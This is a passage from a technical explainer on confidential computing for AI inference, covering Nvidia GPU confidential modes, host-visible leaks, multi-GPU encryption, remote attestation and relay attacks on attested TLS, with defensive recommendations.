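Gu and colleagues worked out how one of Nvidia's drivers gets around this. The driver manages unified memory, which lets the processor and the GPU use the same addresses for data. It first sends SEC2 a list of signed commands, left unencrypted because it contains no secrets. SEC2 verifies the signature, and the commands then set up 16 pairs of channels in the protected region. One channel in each pair alternates between decrypting the next batch of commands and running it. The other tracks its progress and prepares it for the next round. From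 then on, the driver can leave encrypted batches in the bounce buffer, and only their decrypted copies run.

Most GPU programs need no changes to run in confidential mode. The main exceptions are programs that rely on the GPU reading their memory directly. For example, the function cudaHostRegister returns an error because it would give the GPU direct access to memory inside the VM.

### GPU memory is not encrypted

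The record, the weights and the KV cache are unencrypted in the H100's memory. Nertney states this in the 2023 white paper, and Nvidia explains on its developer blog that the compute engines run "plaintext code on plaintext data". Access control keeps software out of this memory, and the chip's packaging makes it hard to reach physically.

Research papers describe GPU memory protection in conflicting ways. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists GPU memory among the places where data is protected but doesn't distinguish access control from encryption, so a reader could easily assume the memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) correctly reports that the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted, but adds that the later B100, from the Blackwell generation, encrypts it. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the memory of both generations as access-controlled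 but unencrypted.

Nvidia's documents support *CloakLM*. The 2025 release notes mention encrypted GPU memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, not for the H100 or the Blackwell B200. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), which updates the white paper for Blackwell, adds encryption between GPUs to the list of features, but not encryption of the GPU's memory.

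The difference between these products probably comes from where the memory is. On the RTX PRO 6000, the memory is in separate chips outside the GPU's package, where an attacker could tap the wires. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the GPU. An interposer fits between a memory module and its socket, but HBM has no socket. An attacker would have to open the package and probe dense wiring, which Gu and colleagues say has a high chance of permanently damaging the chip. Nvidia excludes such sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model.

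The other reason is speed. The GPU reads nearly all of the weights for every token, and *CloakLM* argues that encryption would slow these reads too much. The RTX PRO 6000 suggests that the slowdown is tolerable on at least some GPUs, although its memory is slower than HBM.

The processor encrypts its memory, which still provides some protection if an attacker gets around access control, for instance by reading the memory modules directly. The H100 does not encrypt its memory, so a flaw in its firewall or in Nvidia's firmware could expose prompts and weights in readable form. Most published attacks on Nvidia GPUs assume that the attacker can run code on the same GPU as the victim. Assigning the whole GPU to one VM makes that harder, but an attacker who has taken over the VM can run any code on the GPU.

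### What the host can still see

In a study presented at the machine-learning systems conference MLSys in 2026, Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, also tested whether data stays protected when moving between the VM and the GPU. Their server had two AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, but its software could not yet assign several confidential GPUs to one VM, so they tested a single GPU. They modified Nvidia's open-source drivers to log what passed through them, and copied the shared memory from the hypervisor to find out what an attacker would see. They found six data paths.

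| Data path | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management commands and replies | Can read the headers and change the queue's position markers |
| Transfers with the GSP | Small blocks of driver data | Can tell large transfers from small ones by their timing |
| Memory errors | Reports of invalid memory accesses | Can see when a new report arrives |
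| Unified memory | Commands for managing memory shared by processor and GPU | Can read and change SEC2's queue markers and completion signals |
| Memory wiping | Commands to erase freed memory | Can read the commands and forge completion signals |
| CUDA | Prompts, weights and GPU programs | Unknown, because the code is closed |

The GSP's command queue reveals the most. The driver encrypts each command but leaves its header readable, including a sequence number and the number of pieces in the command. Gu and colleagues used Nvidia's development kit to decode 1,588 types of command, and found that the number of pieces identifies a command's type with high accuracy when there is more than one piece.

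A host can also find this queue easily. A table with 129 entries lists the addresses of the queue's pages, and the first entry is the table's own address. The host can therefore search memory page by page for one that begins with its own address.

The markers that show which command to read next are also in this unprotected memory. Gu and colleagues warn that a host could change them to make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands, but do not report carrying out such an attack. If the GSP's messages use counters in the way Nvidia describes for traffic in and out of the GPU, a repeated or reordered command should fail its check. The host might then be able to do little more than stop the service, which it can do anyway.

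**Transfer times.** Researchers timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP during the life of one VM (453 reads and 3,941 writes). Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because handling the request took up most of it. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host that watches the queue can therefore tell large transfers from small ones and get a hint of what the driver is doing. Nvidia could prevent this by making every request take the same time or by adding random delays.

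These transfers are separate from the copy-engine traffic that carries prompts. But AES-GCM does not hide message length either, so a host watching the bounce buffer may be able to estimate how long the hospital's record is. If the service copies each new token back separately, the host could also count the tokens in the summary.

When SEC2 finishes a job, it writes a completion signal to shared memory so that the driver can continue. SEC2 cannot encrypt, and none of its six keys protects messages from SEC2 to the VM, so the host can forge these signals. For example, the host could report that SEC2 has wiped a block of memory before the wipe finishes. The driver might then reuse memory that still contains an old prompt. That memory remains inside the protected region, and the GPU's firmware wipes everything at the next reset, so the forged signal alone should not expose the prompt to the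 host or the next customer.

The host can also change the markers that SEC2 uses to find its next commands, and so point it to the attacker's own list. However, SEC2 checks the signature on every command and should reject a list that the driver did not sign. The remaining leak, from the memory-error path, reveals only the timing of errors. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because such errors are rare.

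These weaknesses let a host see when the GPU is busy and what kind of management work it is doing, and in some cases interfere with that work. The researchers did not obtain any prompts, model weights or encryption keys through them. The weaknesses matter little to a hospital that wants to hide only the contents of its records, but more to a customer that also needs to hide when and how much it uses the service.

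The study's more serious gap concerns CUDA, the software through which prompts and weights mainly travel. Nvidia distributes its key components without source code. Gu and colleagues replaced the encryption library that CUDA calls and saw that CUDA fetched keys for SEC2 and for the copy engines. They could not see how it protected each kind of data, and they label their account of this as speculation. Customers therefore still depend on Nvidia's own description of the path that matters most to the hospital.

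Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia's product security team. Their paper includes no reply, and Nvidia does not appear to have published one. Older versions of Nvidia's driver signed memory-wipe commands with a general key. Newer versions have two keys dedicated to memory wiping. They use one to sign the commands and do not yet use the other, which is meant for encryption. The researchers think Nvidia may eventually use it to hide the commands from the host.

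## Several GPUs and direct device access: Blackwell and later hardware

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes plus room for the KV cache, so a service has to split it across at least two H100s. DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights, needs 671 gigabytes even at one byte each, which is more than eight H100s can hold. GPUs that share a model exchange data for every token, and confidential mode has to protect that traffic too.

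A common way to divide a model is to give each GPU a slice of every layer. Suppose one result in a layer is 3 × 5 + 2 × 4. One GPU computes 15, another computes 8, and they exchange these partial results so that both can continue with the sum, 23. In Llama-3-70B, the GPUs do this twice in each of 80 layers, and each GPU contributes 8,192 numbers per token each time. At two bytes per number, that is 2.6 megabytes per token from each GPU, or 2.6 gigabytes for the hospital's 1,000-token record. Anyone who recorded these exchanges would have the kind of intermediate state that researchers have recovered prompts from.

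### Hopper: one GPU or all eight

Nvidia supports two confidential arrangements on Hopper GPUs. In the first, a confidential VM has a single GPU, so no data travels between GPUs. Since August 2025, one server has been able to host several such VMs, each with its own GPU. The other arrangement, called Protected PCIe, gives one VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic between the GPUs. Nvidia made this mode generally available with version 570 of its driver. Nvidia doesn't support confidential VMs with two to seven GPUs, so a customer whose model needs two has to rent eight or compress the weights until they fit on one.

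Protected PCIe encrypts the traffic between the VM and the GPUs and still sends it through bounce buffers, but it leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. No other tenant can use those GPUs or switches, and the GPUs' firewalls still keep the host's software out. The unencrypted traffic is mainly exposed to a technician who taps the connections inside the server. Tapping them is harder than plugging an analyser into a PCIe slot, but a hospital that wants protection from the data centre's staff has to account for it.

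The mode also can't replace its encryption keys while a VM is running. Nvidia warns that an attacker with administrator rights or physical access could collect ciphertext and try to break it or the key. To get new keys, the customer has to shut down the VM, start it again and reload the model.

Some functions that speed up communication are also missing. Programs can exchange data between GPUs only through NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, and only over NVLink. CUDA's interprocess communication, which lets separate programs share GPU memory, does not work. Multicast, in which a GPU writes data once and the NVLink switch copies it to the others, does not work either. In the simplest scheme without multicast, a GPU sharing 16 kilobytes of results with seven others has to send each a separate copy, or 112 kilobytes in total.

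### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, at close to the full speed of the link according to the developer-forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. To keep up, software would need hundreds of processor cores per GPU, because a core encrypts a few gigabytes per second and VentureBeat gives the NVLink speed of a Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack as 1.8 terabytes per second. Nertney and Mandakolathur say a Blackwell VM can have up to eight GPUs, which suggests that customers no longer have to take all eight.

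Software support arrived later than the hardware. In August 2025 Nvidia's driver supported only one B200 per confidential VM. A user in the forum thread tried eight, but NVLink did not appear, and the user was told to wait for a later release. The thread ends with a report of working eight-GPU B200 systems on the 590 driver. In July 2026 Nvidia listed eight-GPU servers with the B200 or the newer B300 as supporting confidential computing with NVLink encryption.

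Nvidia's list of missing multicast functions covers Hopper's eight-GPU mode and predates Blackwell's, so it doesn't show whether multicast works on Blackwell. Encryption makes multicast harder. If each pair of GPUs has its own key, the switch cannot make one encrypted message readable to seven receivers. Some NVLink switches can also add up partial results in transit, but they would have to decrypt the numbers first. Developers who depend on these functions should test them before moving a model to a confidential server.

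### Letting the GPU into private memory

Direct device access removes the bounce buffer between the VM and the GPUs by making the GPUs part of the trusted execution environment. Encrypted NVLink alone leaves that buffer in place.

It relies on two standards for PCIe devices. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects the link, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a VM admits a device. The processor needs matching features, which Intel calls TDX Connect and AMD calls SEV-TIO. On Intel machines the TDX module acts as the trusted go-between, and on AMD machines the security processor does. Admission works roughly as follows:

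1. The go-between opens an authenticated session with the GPU. The GPU presents its certificate and signed measurements of its firmware, so the host can't substitute a fake device.
2. The two sides agree on keys and load them into the PCIe hardware at each end. From then on, the hardware encrypts the data in every packet and adds an authentication tag. A technician with a bus analyser records ciphertext, and an altered or replayed packet fails its check. Packet headers normally stay readable, so the analyser can still show addresses and sizes.
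3. The GPU locks its configuration. The hypervisor assigned the GPU to the VM and set up its address ranges, and after this step it cannot change them unnoticed.
4. The VM examines the certificate, the measurements and a report of the locked configuration. If anything is wrong, it refuses the device, which then gets no access to private memory.
5. If the VM accepts, the go-between opens the chosen private pages to the GPU, and the GPU starts work. A mark in each packet distinguishes its trusted requests from ordinary ones. If the host later resets the GPU or tampers with its settings, the GPU leaves the trusted state and loses its access.

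With direct access, the driver no longer has to encrypt or copy the hospital's 4,000 bytes of tokens. They can stay in the VM's private memory until the GPU fetches them. The memory controller then decrypts them with the VM's key, the PCIe hardware encrypts them for the link, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival.

With direct access, a GPU with malicious firmware can read or change every private page the VM has opened to it, whereas through a bounce buffer it can reach only shared pages. The check in step 4 therefore protects the VM's own memory as well as the data sent to the GPU.

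Direct access needs support from the processor, the GPU, the firmware and the driver. Many GPU servers also have a PCIe switch between the processor and the GPUs, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say this switch must pass the encrypted packets through. Hopper GPUs do not support direct access. For Blackwell, the same white paper describes it as an available alternative in one passage and as a future option in another. Nvidia's release notes from that month list only bounce-buffer modes. It is unclear whether any combination of processor, Blackwell GPU and driver that supports direct access was generally available by December 2026, so a customer should assume a bounce buffer unless the cloud company can name the versions that avoid it.

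| Hardware | GPUs in one protected environment | Traffic between GPUs | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | None | Generally available since February 2024 |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Unencrypted | Generally available from driver 570 |
| Blackwell B200, single GPU | 1 | None | Generally available since August 2025 |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 servers | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Listed as supported in July 2026 |
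| Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack | Not stated | Not stated | Support announced in October 2026 |
| Rubin NVL8 server with x86 processors | Not stated | Not stated | Support announced in October 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | Encrypted | Launch planned for autumn 2026 |

Customers who run their services on Kubernetes, the common system for managing containers, can also use the same hardware through Nvidia's Confidential Containers design. Nvidia's *Release Notes* announce the design's first general release. It uses Kata Containers, software that puts each group of containers in its own small VM, so the cluster's operator stays outside the boundary. Nvidia's draft notes for the next version add B300 servers, with one or several GPUs per VM.

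### A whole rack as one environment

Even at one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights needs about 2,000 gigabytes of memory, and eight B200s hold only about 1,440. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, connects 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's own Vera processors in one rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the GPUs, processors and connections between them as a single security domain. VentureBeat reports that NVLink's speed doubles to 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU, and that every bus across the processors, GPUs and NVLink is encrypted. A model can therefore run across dozens of GPUs without sending partial results over an unencrypted link.

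Nvidia also says that the rack protects GPU memory, which could mean encryption or, as on the H100, only access control.

A Vera Rubin rack changes whom the customer has to trust. With a B200 server, the hospital relies on Intel or AMD to protect the VM and on Nvidia to protect the GPUs. In a Vera Rubin rack, Nvidia designs both the CPUs and the GPUs, and connects them with its own NVLink-C2C instead of PCIe. A single company can make the parts work together more easily, and the hospital has fewer suppliers to assess, but a flaw in Nvidia's security design could affect both the CPUs and the GPUs.

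The rack is also very new. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* reported full production in June 2026. Outside researchers have had little time to examine it, whereas they have been finding flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP for years.

### Confidential Bare Metal

On 21 October 2026 Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which is meant to let developers of frontier models run them on dedicated servers owned by other companies. On a bare-metal server, the customer rents the whole machine and installs an operating system directly on it, without a cloud company's hypervisor underneath. Nvidia says model owners "operate and verify the environment themselves", which leaves the infrastructure provider outside the trust boundary.

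The dedicated server thus replaces the confidential VM as the protected unit. The developer's own operating system manages the memory, so the cloud company has no hypervisor it could use to read the weights.

The cloud company still controls the building, the power supply and the server's management computer, and it may have installed the BIOS. A hostile BIOS could alter the developer's operating system because it starts first. The developer therefore has to verify the firmware and everything that starts after it, all of which belongs to the trusted computing base. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, lists hardware isolation, cryptographic attestation and access control as safeguards for models and data in memory. Nvidia's short account does not explain how these safeguards work together, or whether the processor has to encrypt its memory against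 a technician with a probe.

The same announcement extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72, which may be connected to Confidential Bare Metal. The Grace processor's cores come from an Arm design that lacks Realms, Arm's protected VMs, but a developer who controls the whole machine has no hostile hypervisor to keep out and so does not need them. According to Sina, Google is extending support to its A4X Max machines, which use the GB300 version of this rack, and Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to its Model Vault service.

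Confidential Bare Metal suits a developer who wants to protect weights from a cloud company. It gives the hospital less protection, because the developer's administrators now control the operating system on the machine that decrypts the record. The hospital has to trust the developer instead of the cloud company, unless the developer also locks out its own staff and lets the hospital verify this.

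### Traffic between servers

The protections inside a server or rack don't cover the network beyond it. In an ordinary cluster, GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read one GPU's memory and send the data to a second network card, which writes it directly into another GPU's memory. In August 2025, Nvidia listed this feature as incompatible with confidential mode. Opening GPU memory to an unverified network card would defeat the firewall.

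Confidential VMs on two servers can still exchange data, but by a longer route. The first GPU encrypts the data for its bounce buffer, and its VM decrypts it and encrypts it again for the network. The second VM decrypts the data and encrypts it for its own GPU, which decrypts it. This route takes six rounds of encryption or decryption, four of them on the CPUs, while GPUDirect RDMA requires none.

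This is a particular problem for services that split the work of answering a prompt. Processing a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, because the model handles many tokens at once, while generating the reply mostly means repeatedly reading the weights and the KV cache from memory. Many large services therefore use separate groups of GPUs for the two stages. After the first group processes the hospital's record, it has to send the KV cache to the second.

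For Llama-3-70B, the cache takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 328 megabytes for the 1,000-token record. A 400-gigabit network connection could move that in about 7 milliseconds. If encryption and copying limited the transfer to 5 gigabytes per second, it would take about 66 milliseconds, and the cache for a 100,000-token prompt would take more than six seconds. The service can't skip the encryption, because a stolen cache can reveal the prompt. The second machine also has to prove what it is running before the first one sends anything.

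A Vera Rubin rack could partly solve this problem, since a service could assign some of the 72 GPUs to prompts and the rest to replies, and send the cache between them over encrypted NVLink. Services that span several racks still need the network. According to GamesBeat, Vera Rubin's BlueField-4 network processors carry up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second and keep tenants apart. This separation does not hide data from a cloud company that controls the network processor, so the cache has to be encrypted before it reaches the processor. Direct device access could eventually let a VM admit a verified network card as well as a GPU, but the two ends would still have to encrypt data sent over the cable between them.

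## Remote attestation: how a user checks the machine

Before the hospital's software sends a record to a confidential VM with an H100, it has to check signed evidence about the processor, the GPU and the software running on them.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the hospital's client program is about to send a record to a server it has never contacted before.

1. The client picks a random number, the challenge, and sends it to the VM.
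2. The VM creates a new key pair. It hashes the public key together with the challenge and asks the processor for a report that includes the result. Intel and AMD both leave 64 bytes in the report for a value of the VM's choice.
3. The processor returns a signed report with those 64 bytes, the VM's measurement, its settings and the firmware versions.
4. The VM sends the GPU a challenge of its own and gets a second signed report. Software in the VM checks this report and marks the GPU as ready only if everything matches.
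5. The VM sends the client its public key and both reports. A verifier, which can be part of the client, checks the signatures and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of software and firmware that the hospital has agreed to trust.
6. The client hashes the public key and its challenge. If the result equals the 64 bytes in the processor's report, the client encrypts the record so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

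The host carries all these messages and can tamper with them. If it returns a report it saved last week, the 64 bytes come from an old challenge and don't match. They also don't match if the host swaps in its own public key so that it can decrypt the record. If it alters the VM's software before launch, the measurement changes.

A GPU report on its own proves little, because the cloud company could have obtained it from any genuine H100 it owns. But the VM has an encrypted session with the GPU it uses, and the VM's measurement covers the code that checks that GPU, so the hospital's trust in the GPU depends on the processor's report.

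### The processor's signature

On AMD machines, the security processor signs the report with a key that it derives from secrets unique to the chip and from the firmware version. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how their platform, Cocos AI, checks this signature. It downloads a certificate for the chip's key (VCEK) from AMD. An intermediate AMD key (ASK) signed that certificate, and AMD's root key (ARK) signed the intermediate key's certificate. A verifier that already has a copy of AMD's root certificate can check each signature in turn.

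Intel's method has an extra step because only software on the same machine can check the report that the processor produces. Intel's quoting enclave, a small SGX enclave, checks this report and signs it with an attestation key to produce a quote. A second Intel enclave certifies the attestation key using another key, which depends on a secret fused into the chip. Intel issues a certificate for that second key, and the certificate chains up to Intel's root certificate. Intel also publishes signed lists of revoked certificates and current firmware versions, so a verifier can tell when a genuine machine is out of date.

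The launch measurement covers only what is in the VM's memory when it starts, which is often just its firmware. The firmware then measures the kernel, and the kernel can check everything it reads from disk against a single hash, so the chain of hashes extends to Python and the model server. TDX has four registers for measurements taken after launch, but SEV-SNP has none, so services running on it often use a software version of the TPM, an older security chip. Cocos AI's policy file lists the expected TPM values for the firmware, boot loader and kernel, along with the launch measurement and minimum firmware versions.

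Any gap in this chain lets the host change software without changing the result. In August 2026 Edgeless Systems published a critical advisory about such a gap in Contrast, its product for running confidential containers. The policies Contrast generated did not detect every substituted container image, according to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026).

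### The GPU's signature

Each Nvidia GPU has a unique device identity key fused into the chip. The GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and hashes of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. Gu and colleagues traced the five certificates that connect this key to Nvidia.

| Certificate | Source | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key for checking reports; signed with the device identity key |
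| Device identity | GPU | Identifies this GPU as genuine; signed by Nvidia's provisioning authority |
| Provisioner | Driver | Links the device certificate to the next level |
| Model | Driver | Links the provisioner certificate to the root |
| Root | Driver, but replaced by the verifier's own copy | Starting point for trust |

The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root and a matching chain. It also checks Nvidia's revocation service to see whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

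The verifier requests the report only after this step. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these identifiers to download two reference files from Nvidia, checks their signatures, and compares the records with the allowed values in the files. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails the check.

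Nvidia writes the firmware and publishes the values it is checked against. A match therefore shows that the GPU is running firmware Nvidia released, but most of that firmware is closed-source, so the hospital can't build it and compare the result.

### Who has to be honest, and who has to be online

| Step | Who must be honest | What must be reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's report | Intel or AMD | The host, which passes on the messages |
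| Processor's certificates | Intel or AMD | Their certificate services, or a recent copy |
| GPU's report | Nvidia | Nvidia's revocation and reference-file services |
| Comparison | Whoever runs the verifier and whoever chose the reference values | The verifier |
| Release of the key | Whoever holds the key | The key server, each time a VM starts |

Attestation doesn't require an honest host, but the host can stop it by dropping messages. The host can also block only the VM's requests to Nvidia's revocation service. If the VM is configured to continue without a response, the host can use a GPU whose certificate Nvidia has revoked. If the VM requires a response, an outage at Nvidia prevents new VMs from starting. A hospital should require the response and plan for outages.

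Attestation standards describe two ways to involve a verifier. In the background-check model, the client receives the evidence and checks it or passes it to a verifier. In the passport model, the VM takes its evidence to a verifier first and shows the client a signed result. The passport model is simpler for the client, which doesn't need to understand Intel's, AMD's and Nvidia's formats, but the client has to trust the verifier. A hospital that distrusts its cloud company gains little from this model if that company also runs the verifier.

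### Releasing the key

The model's developer wants the same assurance before handing over the weights. The developer stores them encrypted on the server's disk and keeps the decryption key on a key server elsewhere. When a VM starts, it creates a key pair and sends the public key and its attestation reports to the key server. If the reports pass the checks, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the VM's public key and sends it to the VM. The host can see the encrypted weights and key but can't decrypt either.

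Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that in an ordinary Kubernetes cluster, a container gets secrets by presenting an identity to a broker, which relies on the cluster's control plane for that identity. The cluster's operator usually runs the control plane, so they could issue themselves an identity and collect the key. With attestation, the key server relies on the chip's signature instead.

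If AMD discloses a flaw after deployment, the developer can raise the minimum firmware version required for key release, so machines without the update no longer get the key when they start. But a VM that already has the weights keeps them until it shuts down, so the developer also has to restart running VMs.

The key server also becomes a target, because anyone who can change its policy can add the measurement of a program that copies the weights. Sardar and colleagues cite a comment to The Register by Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, that confidential computing does not remove dependencies on other services such as identity and key management. The developer should therefore run the key server on its own premises or inside another TEE that it can check.

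### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report identifies the code that started, but that code can still be harmful. A program that copies each record to an outside address or logs every prompt also gets a valid report, because the processor measures that code along with the rest and signs the result. The hospital sees a 48-byte hash and cannot tell from it what the program does.

A report also doesn't show where the machine is. A processor produces the same kind of report in a guarded data centre as in a workshop where an attacker can tap its memory. Location matters because attackers with physical access have stolen attestation keys and forged reports, most recently on TDX in the DDRop attack by De Meulemeester and colleagues.

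AMD's reports can include a chip identifier, and a hospital could accept only chips on a list from its cloud company. But Sardar and colleagues report that standards participants have asked how a customer obtains a legitimate list, and there is no general answer yet. AMD also lets cloud companies sign reports with a key issued to the company (VLEK) instead of one tied to the chip. The VLEK certificate names the company but not the building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations endorse their own machines, so that a customer can check which organisation a machine belongs to. The customer still has to trust that organisation to keep attackers away from the hardware, but can reject a genuine chip that somebody bought second-hand.

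### Source code, repeatable builds and public logs

The hospital can learn what the code does if the developer publishes the source and a competent reviewer reads it. For a confidential VM, the review must include the settings for the kernel, the model server and the logging system, since a single setting can turn on prompt logging. Someone must then check that the reviewed source produces the program the processor measured, because the measurement covers the finished program and not the source.

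A reproducible build links a program's source code to its measurement. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, and so the same measurement. Most software does not build this way by default. Compilers often insert the time of the build, and packaging tools may store files in whatever order the disk returns them, so a build made one second later can have a different hash. Developers have to keep the timestamps, the file order and the version of every tool and library the same for every build. An outside reviewer can then build the program and confirm that its hash matches the one in the attestation report.

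A developer could still publish a clean version and quietly approve a second one for a single hospital. A public log prevents the developer from hiding this. The developer adds the measurement of every approved version to a list that only grows, and the hospital's client refuses any measurement that isn't on it. Web browsers use similar logs to detect wrongly issued website certificates.

The client can check that a measurement is in the log without downloading the whole log. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which the operator signs. To prove that a measurement is among 1,048,576 entries (2<sup>20</sup>), the operator sends 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The client combines them with the measurement and checks that the result matches the signed hash. If the operator later removed or changed an entry,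 the final hash would change.

The log's operator could show the hospital one list and everyone else another. To detect this, clients or independent observers have to compare the signed hashes they receive. A log also doesn't stop a developer from releasing harmful code to all customers, but it keeps a permanent record of that version for reviewers to find.

A developer with trade secrets in its serving software may refuse to publish the source code. It can still log the measurements, so that customers can confirm they all get the same versions. It can also publish a hash of the weights, without the weights themselves, so that customers can detect a change of model. If it lets an auditor inspect the code, the hospital has to trust that auditor instead of choosing its own reviewer.

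### Attested TLS

Most services connect client and server over TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses. TLS begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and the server sends a certificate and signs the exchange with its private key. Both sides derive encryption keys from the secret, first for the rest of the handshake and then for the data. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the client can also check the software running on the server.

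The report has to be tied to the connection that carries the data. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which describes Intel's RA-TLS, warned that a compromised server could otherwise pass off another machine's report as its own.

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has led a series of studies of this problem using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found diversion attacks on RA-TLS and on a draft internet standard. Both designs send attestation evidence in place of the server's ordinary certificate. The client can check that it has reached a genuine TEE with the right software, but not whose machine it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to another server that passes the same checks. According to *TEE Anchor*, this is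 dangerous only if the attacker can physically attack that other server.

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) then tested seven values that a VM could put in its report to tie the report to a handshake. They started from a version of the protocol that already fixed the diversion attacks. None of the seven prevented relay attacks, in which the client accepts a genuine VM's report but sends its data to the attacker.

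| Value in the report | Known use |
|---|---|
| Random number from the client's TLS greeting | Original design of Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp |
| Separate attestation challenge | None named |
| Early exporter, computed from the client's greeting | None named |
| Server's public key | None named |
| Challenge and early exporter | None named |
| Challenge and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
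| Challenge, public key and early exporter | An earlier version of the draft standard |

### What the attacker needs

What an attacker needs depends on the value included in the report. If the report contains only a random number from the client, an attacker who can intercept the connection doesn't need a stolen key. The attacker can forward the number to a genuine VM, receive a valid report and present it to the client.

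If the report also contains the VM's public key, as in the hospital example, the attacker first has to steal the matching private key. The relay then works as follows:

1. The hospital's client sends its challenge, and the attacker passes it to the genuine VM.
2. The VM returns a valid report containing the hash of the challenge and its public key.
3. The attacker runs a Diffie-Hellman exchange with the hospital and signs it with the stolen key.
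4. Every check succeeds, and the client encrypts the record with keys that it shares with the attacker.

Suppose, using the toy Diffie-Hellman numbers from the H100's start-up, that the hospital and the attacker agree on the secret 2, while the attacker's separate exchange with the VM produces 7. None of the seven values in the report depends on either secret, so the report fits both connections. If the VM had included a hash of its secret, the hospital would have found the hash of 7 instead of the hash of 2 it expected.

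NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists physical access, transient execution attacks and side channels as ways to steal the key. Skyfall recovers keys from registers, so an attacker can steal one without reading all of a VM's memory. TDXdown would be less useful to an attacker against Cocos AI, because it needs many signatures from one key and Cocos AI creates a new key for each connection. Sardar and colleagues add that poor randomness could also expose a key. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return values that were not random enough while reporting success, and a program that relied on them could create a predictable key. The researchers do not claim that this broke any particular attested TLS product.

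The flaw matters most when an attacker can steal one key but not the data. With that key, the attacker can read every record they intercept for as long as the client accepts the key. An attacker who can read everything in the VM already has the records and doesn't need to relay anything.

### The CVE, the fixes and the standards dispute

CVE-2026-33697, published on 26 March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10, covers only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. SC Media also linked the CVE to Meta's system and Contrast in *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers found the same weakness in both, but NVD lists neither under that CVE. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, notes that the security firm Trail of Bits had audited Meta's design without finding the attack. That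 audit did not use formal methods such as ProVerif.

| System | Response by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw in February; no patch when the CVE appeared; later redesigned the protocol |
| Contrast | Advisory in July; versions before 1.16.0 listed as affected |
| Consortium prototype | Declared vulnerable and archived in July |
| Privasys | Advisories in September; moved two libraries to attestation after the handshake |
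| Meta's Private Processing | Still vulnerable according to the researchers in September |

The fixes have not fully solved the problem. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, say that Cocos AI's redesign ties the report to the handshake's keys. But in August, Cocos AI published two more advisories, both critical. One concerned its checks on AMD machines, which could accept a report whose 64-byte field was empty and which therefore wasn't tied to any challenge or key. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) implies that version 1.16.0 of Contrast contains a fix, but Sardar and colleagues still called Contrast vulnerable in September. Another critical flaw in Privasys software appeared in October, with fixes in versions tdx-v0.2.43 and tdx-gpu-v0.6.27 (OffSeq, *CVE-2026-108268*, 2026).

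Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, and point out that the flaw in Cocos AI scores 7.5, higher than hardware attacks such as Fabricked, at 5.9. The scores only weakly support their claim, because Fabricked's score is lowered for requiring administrator rights. Fabricked also needs no stolen key, unlike the Cocos AI flaw.

The researchers propose changing the server's handshake signature to tie the report to the handshake keys. They argue that no design that attests during the handshake can tie the report to the key that encrypts the data, because that key depends on handshake messages sent after the report. They therefore recommend attesting after the handshake. Once the connection is complete, the VM requests a report containing a value derived from that connection's secrets, and the client holds back the record until it has checked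 the report. This exchange can be repeated during a long session, whereas the handshake happens only once.

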